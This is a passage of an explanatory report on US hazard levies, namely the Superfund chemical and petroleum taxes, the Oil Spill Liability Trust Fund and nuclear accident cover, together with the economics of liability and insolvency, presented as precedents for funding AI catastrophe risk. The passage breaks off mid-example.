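# Industry-funded hazard levies as precedents for AI risk funds

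## What is a hazard levy, and what is it supposed to do?

A hazard levy is a compulsory charge that a government places on an industry because the industry's activity can cause serious harm. Statutes use the terms taxes, fees, premiums or assessments for such charges, but these names do not reliably indicate how a charge works. In the United States, oil refiners have paid a charge on each barrel towards the cost of oil spills, chemical makers have paid a charge on each ton towards the cleanup of toxic waste sites, and reactor owners have paid yearly for accident cover. Most of these charges are earmarked, meaning the law reserves the money for a stated purpose.

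### Forms

An excise tax falls on each unit of a good that a firm makes, sells or uses. In *Why Have Separate Environmental Taxes?*, the economist Fullerton (1996) puts the combined 1992 rate of two such taxes on crude oil at 14.7 cents a barrel, less than 1 percent of the price. These were flat levies, which charge careful and careless firms the same amount per unit. A user fee pays for something the government provides, such as a permanent burial place for reactor waste.

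An insurance premium buys a promise that someone else will pay for a loss. American reactor owners paid an average of about $1.1 million in 2025 to insure a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses them. A risk-based premium rises with the payer's estimated risk. A retrospective premium is due only after a member of a pool has an accident. Reactor owners have promised to pay retrospective premiums of up to $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 percent surcharge if damages run higher. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the yearly limit on these payments at $24.7 million per reactor. The limit protects the owners' finances but may delay payments to victims.

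A firm that posts a bond pledges money or buys a guarantee before it starts work, and gets the pledge back if it cleans up afterwards. Bonds, trusts and insurance policies are all forms of financial assurance, which a firm must hold to show that it can pay for cleanup.

The forms overlap in practice. One can defend the tax on crude oil as a compulsory insurance premium against spills, although Fullerton points out that an oil company that has an accident cannot draw on the fund. The fund covers only costs that the government cannot recover from the liable firm.

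### Purposes and design

A levy can pay for harm already done, build up money for harm still to come, or discourage the harm. These purposes call for different rates. The cost of cleaning up a dump abandoned decades ago is unrelated to the damage that a ton of chemicals may do next year, so a tax that raises the right sum for the cleanup would match that damage only by luck. Fullerton finds the same ambiguity in the slogan "polluter pays", which can mean putting a price on each unit of pollution, for efficiency, or collecting a suitable total from whoever was responsible, for fairness. He concluded that Congress had mostly pursued fairness and revenue. Zupko (2022) read the statutes and likewise found charges that recover the government's cost of dealing with the harm rather than discourage it.

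A levy's effect can also differ from its purpose. The US tax on ozone-depleting chemicals is structured like a deterrent, multiplying a base amount by a factor for each substance, from 0.1 for methyl chloroform to 10 for one of the halons used in fire extinguishers. By Fullerton's account, Congress meant the tax to capture the windfall profits that limits on production would create, but manufacturers then cut production below those limits.

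The following chapters describe every scheme by four design choices: what the government levies the charge on, at what rate, when it collects, and who holds the money. *Issues in the Design of Environmental Excise Taxes* (Barthold 1994) uses a similar framework but gives more attention to who pays and to the other policies a tax must accommodate.

A hazard levy can be charged on an input such as crude oil, an output such as electricity, or the waste itself. A charge on waste is the most closely tied to the harm, but it gives firms a reason to hide their waste. Fullerton describes how a driver can take a tank truck full of waste into a truck wash, start the sprayers and open the drain. Crude oil arriving at a refinery is easier to count, and only about 340 firms paid the main petroleum tax in 1992. But a charge on crude oil is less closely tied to the harm. The oil spill tax rate was the same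 whether the oil moved by pipeline, in a single-hulled tanker or in a double-hulled tanker, which is harder to rupture.

Legislators can base the rate of a levy on the revenue they want to raise or on an estimate of the harm. They based the American taxes that feed cleanup funds on revenue. If the government collects the money early, it is available even if the payer later goes bankrupt. A retrospective premium is collected only after an accident, so businesses keep the cash until then, and collecting it depends on the members still being solvent.

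The holder may be a private insurer, a mutual insurer (one owned by the firms it insures), a trustee or the government. A federal trust fund is just an account in the US budget that records earmarked receipts, and the government can usually spend the balance only as Congress allows. The backstop is the party that pays once every other source of money has run out. This is usually the government, though for reactor accidents the law commits Congress only to decide whether further relief is needed.

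### The economist's benchmark

The usual standard for the rate goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare*, he examined cases in which a business harms people who are neither its customers nor its suppliers. Factory smoke, for example, damaged buildings and vegetables, dirtied washing and forced households to use more artificial light, and the factory paid for none of it. A contract between the factory and its customers can't fix this, because the people harmed are not parties to it. Pigou proposed that the state correct this with taxes. One of his examples was an earmarked levy, the British duty on petrol and motor-car licences that paid for roads, though he thought it a "very incomplete and partial" application of the principle.

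The benchmark for accidents is a charge on each additional unit of a risky activity equal to the expected harm that unit does to others. Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would cause. A firm facing this charge will expand only when the extra output is worth at least its production cost plus the expected harm to others.

A hazard levy should influence how carefully firms work as well as how much they do. It deters carelessness only if taking more care lowers the firm's own bill. Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf distinguish these two effects in *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax on Pollution*. A tax on pollution reduces both the pollution per unit of output and the number of units produced. A tax on petrol may persuade people to drive less, but it gives them no reason to fit better pollution controls.

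*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2010) models a tax that depends only on the amount of activity. Firms in the model take no precautions, because precautions cost money and don't lower the tax. The best the government can then do is set the tax at the expected harm from each unit of activity carried out without precautions. This leads firms to choose the right amount of activity given the lack of precautions, but the activity is still more dangerous than it needs to be.

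### Two plants

Imagine two chemical plants that each use 1,000 tons of feedstock a year and pay a flat levy of $10 a ton, or $10,000 a year. The older plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a release that does $50 million of damage, and the newer plant has a 1-in-10,000 chance of the same release. Expected harm is therefore $50,000 a year, or $50 a ton, at the older plant and $5,000 a year, or $5 a ton, at the newer one.

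The levy undercharges one plant and overcharges the other, and no single rate can fix that. If the government cannot tell the plants apart, the best flat rate in Shavell's model is the average expected harm, here $27.50 a ton. At that rate, the older plant would still run too much and the newer one too little.

Suppose a safety measure costing $20,000 a year would make the older plant as safe as the newer one. It would prevent $45,000 of expected harm, so it is worth having. But whether the owner installs it depends on how much the owner's own expected bill would fall.

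| Arrangement | Yearly bill without the measure | Yearly bill with it | Owner's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat levy of $10 a ton | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Exact risk-based premium | $50,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| Strict liability, owner can pay $50 million | $50,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| Strict liability, owner has only $10 million | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| Full insurance at a premium that ignores care | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

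Strict liability requires a firm to pay for the harm it causes, whether or not it was negligent. If the owner can afford to pay for all of that harm, strict liability works as well as a perfect premium and requires far less information, because a court only has to measure the damage after a release, while an insurer or tax office must estimate the risk beforehand.

The owner with $10 million is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages for which a court could hold it liable. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they have only $30,000 to lose. Let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, *L* the loss and *y* the owner's assets. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, but an owner who is indifferent to risk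 and has less than *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. In the example, the safety measure lowers the yearly probability by 0.0009, so it pays for itself only if the owner has more than about $22.2 million at stake.

A negligence rule slightly strengthens the incentive to install the measure, because an owner who does so has taken proper care and owes nothing. The threshold drops to $20 million, but a firm with $10 million still falls below it.

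Dari Mattiacci and De Geest (2003) note that a legal cap on liability has the same effect as a shortage of assets, and American law has capped what reactor owners owe since 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits that cap with encouraging private investment in nuclear power. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* describes conditions under which firms that cannot be made to pay for all the harm they cause spend too much on precautions rather than too little. In its analysis, this never happens when the precautions only limit the size of an accident.

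### Insurance, bonds and liability

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance. Full cover for the older plant would cost $50,000 a year at a fair price, and $40,000 of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. This is the case for making cover compulsory. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is and price the policy accordingly, compulsory cover gives the firm the right incentives for both how much care it takes and how much it operates.

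Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because someone else bears part of the loss. If the insurer cannot see how much care the insured takes, the result may be worse than having no insurance. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover on a nuclear plant. Without the policy, the utility might pay for extra inspections and better training because its own $200 million would be at risk, but with the policy it may not bother unless the insurer checks. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance altogether, apparently because it worried about moral hazard.

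A bond, or a rule that firms must hold a minimum amount of assets to operate, puts the firm's own money back at risk. Shavell (2005) analyses such rules as a response to firms that take too little care and enter dangerous businesses too readily. But the rules are crude, as an example from Shavell's earlier paper shows. He imagined a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected harm was only about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would shut out some firms that would gladly pay the $100,000.

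Liability gives better incentives to those who can pay, but a levy is still useful, partly because victims do not always sue. They may be unable to trace the harm to its source. In Shavell's 2010 model, the best policy is to impose liability in full and tax only the expected harm that liability misses. Suppose that the older plant's owner is rich but that victims would sue successfully only half the time. The safety measure would still save the owner $22,500, enough to justify it, and a tax of $2,500 a year would cover the remaining expected harm.

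Shavell conjectured that taxes are well suited to widespread pollution, where each unit does similar damage and lawsuits are hard to bring, and that liability is well suited to most accidents, including oil spills. But his model left out insolvency, and he conceded in a note that insolvency weakens liability more than it weakens a tax. A firm with $10 million can pay a $50,000 tax every year but could not pay $50 million in damages. The larger the possible disaster relative to the firm, the stronger the argument for charging in advance, as long as someone can estimate the risk well enough to set the charge.

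### The schemes

The main American schemes differ on nearly every design choice.

| Scheme | What the charge falls on | When firms pay | Who holds the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund taxes for toxic waste sites | Crude oil, listed chemicals and some imported chemical products | As they receive, sell or import the goods | Federal trust fund |
| Oil spill tax | Crude oil and imported petroleum products | As oil reaches a refinery or enters the country | Federal trust fund |
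| Nuclear waste fee | Electricity from reactors | During operation | Federal trust fund |
| Reactor accident cover | Reactor sites, then individual reactors | Yearly, with a retrospective premium after an accident | Private insurers; the owners keep the retrospective part until it falls due |
| Reactor decommissioning funds | Each reactor's owner, often through electricity bills | Mostly over the reactor's working life | Mostly separate trusts |
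| Coal reclamation fee | Coal, by the ton | As they mine it | Federal trust fund |
| Mine cleanup bonds | Each mine | Before mining starts | The regulator, or a company that guarantees the sum |
| Deposit insurance premiums | Banks, at rates that rise with estimated risk | Quarterly | Federal deposit insurance fund |

People who worry about AI catastrophes have turned to hazard levies because the damage could far exceed what any developer owns. That would leave victims unpaid and developers with too little reason to be careful. A levy could collect money before a disaster, and it could make safer development cheaper if developers who took more precautions paid a lower rate.

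## How were the Superfund taxes set, and who paid for the cleanups?

Superfund is the US programme for cleaning up the country's worst toxic waste sites. Congress created it in 1980 through the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA) and financed it mainly with taxes on crude oil and chemicals. The taxes lapsed at the end of 1995. Laws passed in 2021 and 2022 brought back the taxes on chemicals and crude oil, but these have raised much less than the government expected.

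### Love Canal and the 1980 law

In the 1940s the Hooker Chemical Company began dumping drums of waste into Love Canal, an abandoned canal near Niagara Falls, New York. It sold the filled-in site to the city for $1 in 1953, and a school and family houses went up nearby. By 1978 toxic chemicals had seeped into basements, and the state health department was finding birth defects, miscarriages and epilepsy among the residents. President Carter declared an emergency, and the state began moving families out. The Senate environment committee described the case in its July 1980 report on a forerunner of CERCLA, reprinted in *Superfund* (Needham and Menefee, 1983). The state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had by then spent more than $30 million at the site, and the committee expected the total to reach $125 million.

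The government could sue to make a known, solvent owner clean up a dangerous dump, though the committee thought such suits would be slow and uncertain. The government had no good remedy when the owner had vanished or gone bankrupt. One federal fund paid for chemical spills, but it held only $35 million, covered only spills into navigable waters, and was almost empty by May 1980.

CERCLA combined liability with a fund. EPA looks for the firms that produced or transported the waste and the owners and operators of the site, and asks them to carry out and pay for the cleanup. If they refuse, EPA can do the work with money from the fund and sue them for the cost. If none of them can pay, the state pays 10 percent of the cost, or at least half if the state or a local government ran the site, and the fund covers the rest.

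The committee wanted liability to be strict, and also joint and several, which means the government can collect the whole bill from any one responsible firm. It also wanted to reserve a third of the fund for victims' medical bills, lost wages and other losses, but Congress limited the money mostly to cleanup.

The fee was meant to raise money, and only the liability was meant to make firms more careful. When Senator Edmund Muskie asked what deterrent there was in the fee, the EPA official Thomas Jorling replied that it was "not designed to be a deterrent".

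### Why Congress taxed feedstocks

The first version of the Senate bill would have charged the firms that generated hazardous substances. The government would have had to collect from at least 260,000 of them, even after exempting several hundred thousand very small ones. The committee expected paperwork, lawsuits and delays, and worried that the charge would encourage the wrong behaviour, presumably including illegal dumping. It decided to place the charge on feedstocks instead, the basic materials from which firms make other chemicals. A charge on 46 feedstocks would cover virtually all hazardous products and wastes, with fewer than 1,000 payers.

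The committee then worked backwards from a revenue target of $800 million a year once the fund was fully running, with $700 million to come from industry and $100 million from general revenue. It divided industry's share roughly according to who produced the waste. Surveys had found about three times as much organic hazardous waste as inorganic, so taxes on petrochemicals would raise 65 percent of the share and taxes on inorganic materials 20 percent. A tax on crude oil would raise the other 15 percent, because waste oil often turned up in dumps.

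This target was well below the likely cost. EPA believed that more than 2,000 dumps threatened public health and that containing them would cost an average of $3.6 million each, or more than $7 billion in all. The committee's fund would have totalled $4.1 billion over six years, and it also had to pay for spills and victims. Congress then passed a much smaller version. *Economic Impacts of Superfund Taxes* (1994), a study for EPA by the consultants Industrial Economics, puts the original taxes at $1.5 billion for 1981 to 1985, with 85 percent coming from chemicals. The study takes these figures from the 1980 Senate report, so they are planned amounts rather than actual receipts.

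The final law taxed petroleum and 42 feedstocks. Congress set the rate for each chemical at 2 percent of its estimated wholesale price in 1980 or at a fixed sum, whichever was lower. The fixed sum was $4.87 a ton for organic chemicals and $4.45 a ton for inorganic ones. Xylene, for example, sold for about $260 a ton. Two percent of that would have been $5.20, so the tax was the fixed $4.87.

The 2 percent limit protected the industry. EPA's administrator had told the committee in 1979 that fees below 2 percent would, at worst, slightly slow the industry's growth. Nothing in the formula measured how dangerous a chemical was, as Industrial Economics' figures for 1982 show:

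| Chemical | Tax per ton | Price per ton | Tax as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene | $4.87 | $360 | 1.35% |
| Xylene | $4.87 | $340 | 1.43% |
| Chlorine | $2.70 | $85 | 3.18% |
| Sulfuric acid | $0.26 | $54 | 0.49% |
| Mercury | $4.45 | $10,853 | 0.04% |

The tax on a ton of mercury, a potent poison, was lower than the tax on a ton of ethylene, the main raw material for plastics. As a share of price, the ethylene tax was about 33 times as high. Many of the tax rates on inorganic chemicals were also far below 2 percent of the price, and the consultants could not explain why.

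Congress later changed the xylene rate more to raise revenue than to reflect risk. In 1986 it clarified that the tax did not apply to certain separated forms of xylene, which meant refunding tax that firms had already paid. To recover the money, it raised the rate on the remaining xylene to $10.13 a ton until the end of 1992. By 1991 xylene sold for only $236 a ton, so the tax had reached 4.3 percent of the price, more than twice the original limit. The present rate is $9.74 a ton, which is 2 percent of the price if xylene sells for $487 a ton and 1 percent at $974.

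The companies that paid the taxes probably did not bear most of the cost. EPA's administrator expected buyers of the finished products to pay virtually all of it through higher prices. The committee saw this as an advantage because it would spread the cost across every industry that used the chemicals. Industrial Economics also thought firms would pass on the tax, since demand for many feedstocks hardly changes with price.

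### The 1986 additions

Congress expanded the programme in 1986 after a long argument about how to finance it. One option was to return to taxing waste. In 1984 the House voted 323 to 33 for a bill with a tax on the land disposal of hazardous substances. The tax was meant to discourage unsound disposal and raise revenue, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 831*. The Senate Finance Committee's *Superfund Revenue Act of 1985* (1985) proposed a tax of 0.08 percent on manufacturers' sales of almost any physical product. This tax would have had a very broad base, but most of the manufacturers paying it would have had little to do with toxic waste.

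The 1986 law raised the petroleum tax from 0.79 cents a barrel to 8.2 cents for domestic crude oil and 11.7 cents for imports. Two years later, Congress set both rates at 9.7 cents to comply with trade agreements. The 1986 law also taxed imported products made from the listed chemicals, charging what would have been owed on those chemicals if the products had been made in the United States. It also taxed corporate income above $2 million at 0.12 percent, regardless of the company's business.

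These changes moved much of the burden away from the chemical industry. Between 1987 and 1991, petroleum supplied about 45 percent of the tax revenue, the corporate income tax about 35 percent and chemicals about 20 percent. Insurers, banks and communications companies together paid a fifth of the corporate tax. Five chemicals (ethylene, propylene, xylene, benzene and chlorine) accounted for more than 80 percent of what firms owed under the feedstock tax.

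Even then, receipts over the five years were about $5.9 billion, short of the $6.7 billion Congress had expected. The corporate tax caused most of the gap, but the tax on imported chemical products fell further short in proportion, raising $29 million of an expected $57 million.

### After the taxes lapsed

The authority to collect the taxes ended on 31 December 1995. Members of every later Congress introduced bills to restore them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Tax Legislation in the 117th Congress* (2021), but none succeeded until 2021.

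At first the programme could draw on the fund's existing balance. The unobligated balance, the money not yet committed to any project, peaked at $3.8 billion in 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Taxes or General Revenues*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, used a slightly different measure, the money Congress had not yet appropriated. Its *Status of the Superfund Trust Fund* (1998) found $2.63 billion in September 1997 and about $1.38 billion after Congress had funded the programme for fiscal year 1998. A later GAO report, *Information on the Program's Funding and Status*, estimated $1.4 billion at the end of fiscal year 1999. The unobligated balance reached zero at the end of fiscal year 2003.

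General revenue then took over. It supplied almost all of the programme's appropriations from 2004 to 2008. GAO calculated where the fund's income came from before and after the taxes expired:

| Source of income | Fiscal years 1981–1995 | Fiscal years 1996–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Superfund taxes | 68% | 6% |
| General revenue | 17% | 59% |
| Interest | 9% | 16% |
| Fines, penalties and recovered costs | 6% | 19% |

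The last row is only a small part of what liable parties paid, because when a company cleans up a site itself, it pays its own contractors and the money never enters the fund. The fund's accounts therefore can't show how the total cost of cleanup was divided between liable firms and everyone else. They show who paid for the government's part, which was increasingly the taxpayer after 1995. Liability itself did not lapse, so EPA could still pursue companies connected to a site.

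Annual government appropriations also fell by about a third, from $1,884 million in fiscal year 1993 to $1,242 million in 2004 (in 2003 dollars), according to GAO's *Superfund Program*. Part of that decline may have come before the taxes lapsed. By 2021, construction at 49 sites was waiting for money. EPA cleared this backlog in fiscal year 2022 with help from a one-off payment of $3.5 billion from general revenue, not with the new taxes.

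### The return of the taxes

The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 restored the chemical taxes from 1 July 2022 until the end of 2031, at twice their old rates. It also widened the tax on imports. Previously the government could add a product to the list of taxed imports only if taxable chemicals made up more than half of its weight or value, and the new law lowered that threshold to 20 percent.

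The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 restored the petroleum tax from January 2023 with no end date. The rate started at 16.4 cents a barrel and rises each year with inflation, while the chemical rates are fixed in dollars. Congress had repealed Superfund's expired corporate income tax in 2014 and did not revive it.

In the first figures, the chemical taxes raised far less than forecast, while the petroleum tax came fairly close. *Superfund tax shortfall* (Bogardus and Borst, 2024) reports that EPA had expected almost $1.7 billion from chemicals for fiscal year 2024 and received $473 million, a shortfall of about 72 percent. Petroleum brought in $732 million against an expected $858 million.

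EPA then cut its forecast for fiscal year 2025 to $2.17 billion, with $1.15 billion from chemicals and $1.02 billion from petroleum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025). The Treasury certified about $1.61 billion in receipts for that year, according to OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund*, a copy of the White House budget office's instructions for the account. The two figures may cover different years' receipts, because EPA spends each year's receipts in the following year and the forecast may refer to the year of spending. The certified total also does not separate the two taxes, but if petroleum produced the forecast $1.02 billion, chemicals produced only about $590 million.

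Officials mostly blamed the difficulty of forecasting a new tax. A Treasury spokesperson told Bogardus and Borst that such gaps are not unusual and that estimates would improve after a year of collections. Trade groups blamed complicated rules that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had not finished. One of them, the Alliance for Chemical Distribution, suggested that importers might have stopped bringing in some products to avoid calculating the tax, but it had not heard of any member doing so.

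Tax figures from 1991 suggest that the forecast of $1.7 billion was far too high. Firms owed $288 million in feedstock tax that year, so doubling the rates on the same quantities would produce about $575 million, which is much closer to what the government collected than to the forecast. This is only a rough check, because chemical production has changed since 1991. But reaching $1.7 billion would have required either a huge increase in taxable production or more than $1 billion from the import tax, which had yielded only $12 million in 1991.

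The wider import tax was also slow to take effect, because an importer owes nothing on a product until it is on the official list. The IRS added dozens of products, including nylon 6 and many synthetic rubbers, but these additions took effect only in January 2026. For most of these products, firms can claim related refunds dating back to July 2022, so the additions could reduce net receipts before they increase them.

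The shortfall matters more because Congress has used the taxes to replace other funding. According to an October 2024 EPA briefing, the taxes were originally meant to supplement the annual appropriation, but Congress cut the appropriation by $744.5 million for fiscal year 2024, and EPA used tax money to cover part of the cut. The White House requested only $283 million in regular funding for fiscal year 2026, according to EPA's *Fiscal Year 2026 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2025). Even so, EPA entered that year with $1.2 billion in uncommitted excise tax money.

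### Is it "polluter pays"?

Supporters call the Superfund taxes "polluter pays" taxes. Representative Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat who campaigned for their return, said they would save Americans $1.2 billion in a single year. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main lobby group, rejects the label, objecting that the tax falls on all chemical manufacturers, including those with no connection to a Superfund site. It says the tax makes its members pay again, because they have already paid to clean up the sites they contaminated and have covered the shares of bankrupt companies at sites with several responsible parties.

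The industry is right that the tax, a flat levy, does not depend on a company's record. The Congressional Research Service notes that a company both taxed and liable for cleanup may pay more than the cost of the contamination it caused.

The fund exists for sites where the government cannot make the responsible parties pay, and the industry's poor records often contributed to that problem. A congressional survey of the 53 largest chemical companies, conducted before the 1980 law, found that managers at 37 percent of their facilities did not know where all of the chemical waste produced since 1950 had gone. Not all of that waste was hazardous. Still, when nobody can trace waste to a particular company, charging the industry that probably produced it is a reasonable second best. The Senate committee made a similar case for charging those "generically associated" with the problem who still profited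 from the chemicals.

This argument is weaker for the other taxes. CERCLA does not cover oil spills or petroleum leaking from underground tanks, yet taxes on petroleum have raised more than taxes on chemicals since 1987. Congress justified the petroleum tax by pointing out that chemicals made from crude oil are common contaminants, but most crude oil becomes fuel. The old corporate income tax was the least connected to hazardous substances, since a bank could owe it without ever handling one.

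In Fullerton's terms, the taxes follow "polluter pays" as a rule about which group should fund the cleanup, not as a price on pollution. Whether they meet that standard of fairness depends on who ends up bearing the cost. If companies pass the taxes on in their prices, as EPA expected in 1979, the public pays whether the money comes from excise taxes or general revenue. Households that buy more fuel and plastic pay more under the excise taxes, while general revenue spreads the cost according to the rest of the tax system.

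### The repeal bills

Republicans in Congress want to abolish both taxes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chemical Tax Repeal Act* (2025) went to the Ways and Means Committee in January 2025, and a Senate version went to the Finance Committee in February. In February 2026 Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming and Representative Mike Carey of Ohio reintroduced a separate bill to end the petroleum tax, as Borst (2026) reported in *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax*. Nine other senators joined Barrasso in sponsoring the U.S. Senate's *Pay Less at the Pump Act of 2026* (2026).

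Carey argues that the bill would make energy cheaper, but the saving would be small. A barrel holds 42 gallons, so a tax of 16.4 cents a barrel adds about 0.4 cents to the cost of a gallon, even if refiners pass on all of it. The revenue is substantial for Superfund, so Congress would have to replace it or accept fewer cleanups. In March 2026 the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed the bill as in committee.

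## How does the oil spill fund work, and why has its tax lapsed?

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for cleanup and losses from oil spills in US waters when the company responsible does not pay or has reached a legal limit on what it owes. Until the end of 2025, a flat levy of 9 cents a barrel, charged on top of Superfund's petroleum tax, went into the fund. The levy lapsed because the law gave it an end date and Congress did not extend it. By then the fund was earning more in interest than it had recently been spending.

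Congress created the fund in 1986 but gave it no money until after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 then put the fund into operation and merged several older liability funds into it.

### From spill to payment

The Coast Guard manages the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund and can spend $50 million a year from it on removing oil and assessing damage to natural resources, without asking Congress first. Before 1990, federal money for spills was widely thought inadequate and victims struggled to recover their losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Sands and the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund*.

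The company responsible for the tanker must pay for the cleanup, the damage to natural resources and certain economic losses, such as damaged property and lost profits. Its only defences are an act of God, an act of war or the conduct of certain third parties. The company often hires its own cleanup crews, under the direction of a federal coordinator, and pays them directly rather than through the fund.

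If the company does not pay, fishermen, hotel owners and others with losses can claim from the fund. The government then bills the company and can sue it. Any money it recovers goes into the fund, as do fines under the water pollution laws. Two Congressional Research Service reports differ on how freely the fund can pay claims. The oil-sands report treats claims as exempt from yearly votes and limited only by a cap on each incident, whereas *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) counts them toward the $150 million a year that the fund can pay without a new vote.

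The fund covers costs above a company's liability limit, and a company that has already paid more than its limit can ask the fund to reimburse the difference. This qualifies Fullerton's point that an oil company cannot draw on the fund after an accident. In effect, the fund gives spillers free insurance against very large bills, since the tax never depended on a company's own risk.

### The limits

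The liability limit depends on where the oil came from. For a ship, it generally rises with tonnage, subject to a minimum. The party responsible for an offshore facility, such as a drilling rig, owes all removal costs plus damages up to a cap. Congress set that cap at $75 million in 1990, and BOEM (2023), the federal offshore energy agency, raised it to about $167.8 million. For pipelines and other onshore facilities, a single limit covers both cleanup and damages. The Coast Guard raised that limit from $350 million to $634 million in 2015 and adjusted it again in 2019. Its *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* (2022) further adjusted the limits for onshore facilities and ships.

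These adjustments follow consumer prices, and the law requires the government to consider them at least every three years. Without them, inflation would gradually move the cost of spills from companies to the fund.

A company loses its liability limit if it caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule. It also loses the limit if it fails to report the spill or cooperate with officials. These exceptions preserve some incentive to take care, but only for a company that can afford to pay more than the limit.

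Ship operators must also hold financial assurance, usually a guarantee from an insurer or another company. Victims can claim directly against the guarantor, according to the Coast Guard rules reproduced by Lexaris, a legal database. But the guarantor generally owes no more than the guaranteed amount, and it can refuse to pay if the shipowner caused the spill through wilful misconduct. The guarantee is therefore least useful in some of the cases where the owner's liability is unlimited.

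The fund itself can pay at most $1.5 billion for any one incident, of which no more than $750 million can go to natural resource damage. Congress raised these caps in December 2022 from $1 billion and $500 million, the levels it had set in 1990. This 50 percent increase was much smaller than the rise in prices, which more than doubled the offshore damages limit over about the same period.

If the fund runs short, it pays claims in full in the order officials settled them, so later claimants may get nothing. Under the *Internal Revenue Code*, claims against the fund can be paid only from the fund, which has not been able to borrow from the Treasury since 1994. Congress would therefore have to pass a new law to pay the remaining victims.

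### A tax with an end date

The tax has started and stopped several times:

| Period | Tax per barrel |
|---|---|
| 1990 to 1994 | 5 cents |
| 1995 to early 2006 | None |
| April 2006 until the increase under a 2008 law | 5 cents |
| From that increase to 2016 | 8 cents |
| 2017 and 2018, with a short gap in early 2018 | 9 cents |
| 2019 | None |
| 2020 to 2025 | 9 cents |
| From 1 January 2026 | None |

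The tax expired on 31 December 2017. Congress restored it in February 2018, as Dawid (2018) reported in *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Reenacted*.

Under a 1989 law, the tax would stop in any quarter when the fund's balance reached $1 billion and start again when it fell below that. Congress raised the threshold to $2.7 billion in 2005 and abolished it in 2008. The Senate Finance Committee had said that a similar proposal would make the tax simpler to administer. After 2008, the tax stopped only when its legal authority ran out, regardless of the fund's balance.

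The first long lapse in the tax reduced the fund's balance, which fell to $485 million in fiscal year 2006 even though the fund had received $301 million from the old Trans-Alaska pipeline fund in 1995 and 2000. That balance was less than half of the $1 billion the fund was then allowed to pay for one incident.

The fund had much more money when the tax lapsed most recently. Members of the previous Congress had proposed a permanent tax of 10 cents a barrel, but by June 2025 nobody in the new Congress had introduced a similar bill. In January 2026, the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) confirmed that the combined tax on petroleum for the year would be 18 cents a barrel, all of it for Superfund, instead of the planned 27 cents. Congress does not appear to have revived the oil spill tax since.

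A bill in Congress would repeal Superfund's petroleum tax. If it passed while the oil spill tax remained lapsed, crude oil would carry neither tax. One of the bill's sponsors represents Oklahoma, which has 18 current or former Superfund priority sites, according to *Lankford backs bill that would cut oil tax for Superfund cleanup* (Bennett-Steele, 2026).

### Does a $9.6 billion fund need a tax?

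The fund held $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal year 2024. It earned $362 million in interest that year, more than its recent annual appropriations, and the White House budget office expected similar interest in the next two years. The tax had raised about $500 million a year, so interest replaces roughly 70 percent of the lost revenue. The fund will also receive $76 million a year until 2031 from a penalty settlement over the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* spill.

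Opponents of renewing the tax can therefore argue that the fund will keep growing without it in ordinary years. Catastrophic spills in US waters have been rare, and a larger reserve would cost money now and might never be needed.

Supporters of the tax worry about years with unusually large spills. An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news outlet, argued that letting the tax expire exposed the country to the risk of another major disaster. In *Congress must reinstate the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)*, the Great Lakes group Flow Water Advocates fears a rupture of Line 5, an oil pipeline in the region. It suggests that Superfund could help pay for oil spills in the meantime, but this is doubtful because the Superfund law excludes petroleum.

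The fund can pay at most $1.5 billion for a single spill, about 16 percent of its 2024 balance. Emptying it would take more than six spills of that size, which weakens the argument that one huge spill could do so. The case for a tax is stronger if Congress wants the fund to cover catastrophic losses in full, but Congress would then also have to raise the cap.

### The Deepwater Horizon test

In April 2010 the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig caught fire in the Gulf of Mexico, and the spill that followed released more than 100 million gallons of oil. BP and the other responsible companies paid about $67 billion, in 2018 dollars. That is about seven times what the fund held in 2024 and 45 times the most it can now pay for one incident.

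Even a year after the spill, the cost was hard to predict. *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* (Ramseur, 2011) reported that BP then expected to pay about $41 billion, including possible fines. Inflation and the inclusion of other companies account for some of the difference between the two figures, but a fund sized to match BP's estimate would probably still have been too small.

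The fund bore little of this cost. Its spending rose sharply in 2010, but the companies reimbursed most of what it paid out. It will gain from the disaster because it receives a fifth of BP's $5.5 billion water pollution penalty. Most victims were paid because BP was rich, and the fund mainly helped by providing cash quickly.

A poorer company would have left most of the bill unpaid. Suppose a spill today caused $60 billion in cleanup costs and other losses, not counting fines, and that the company had lost its liability limit:

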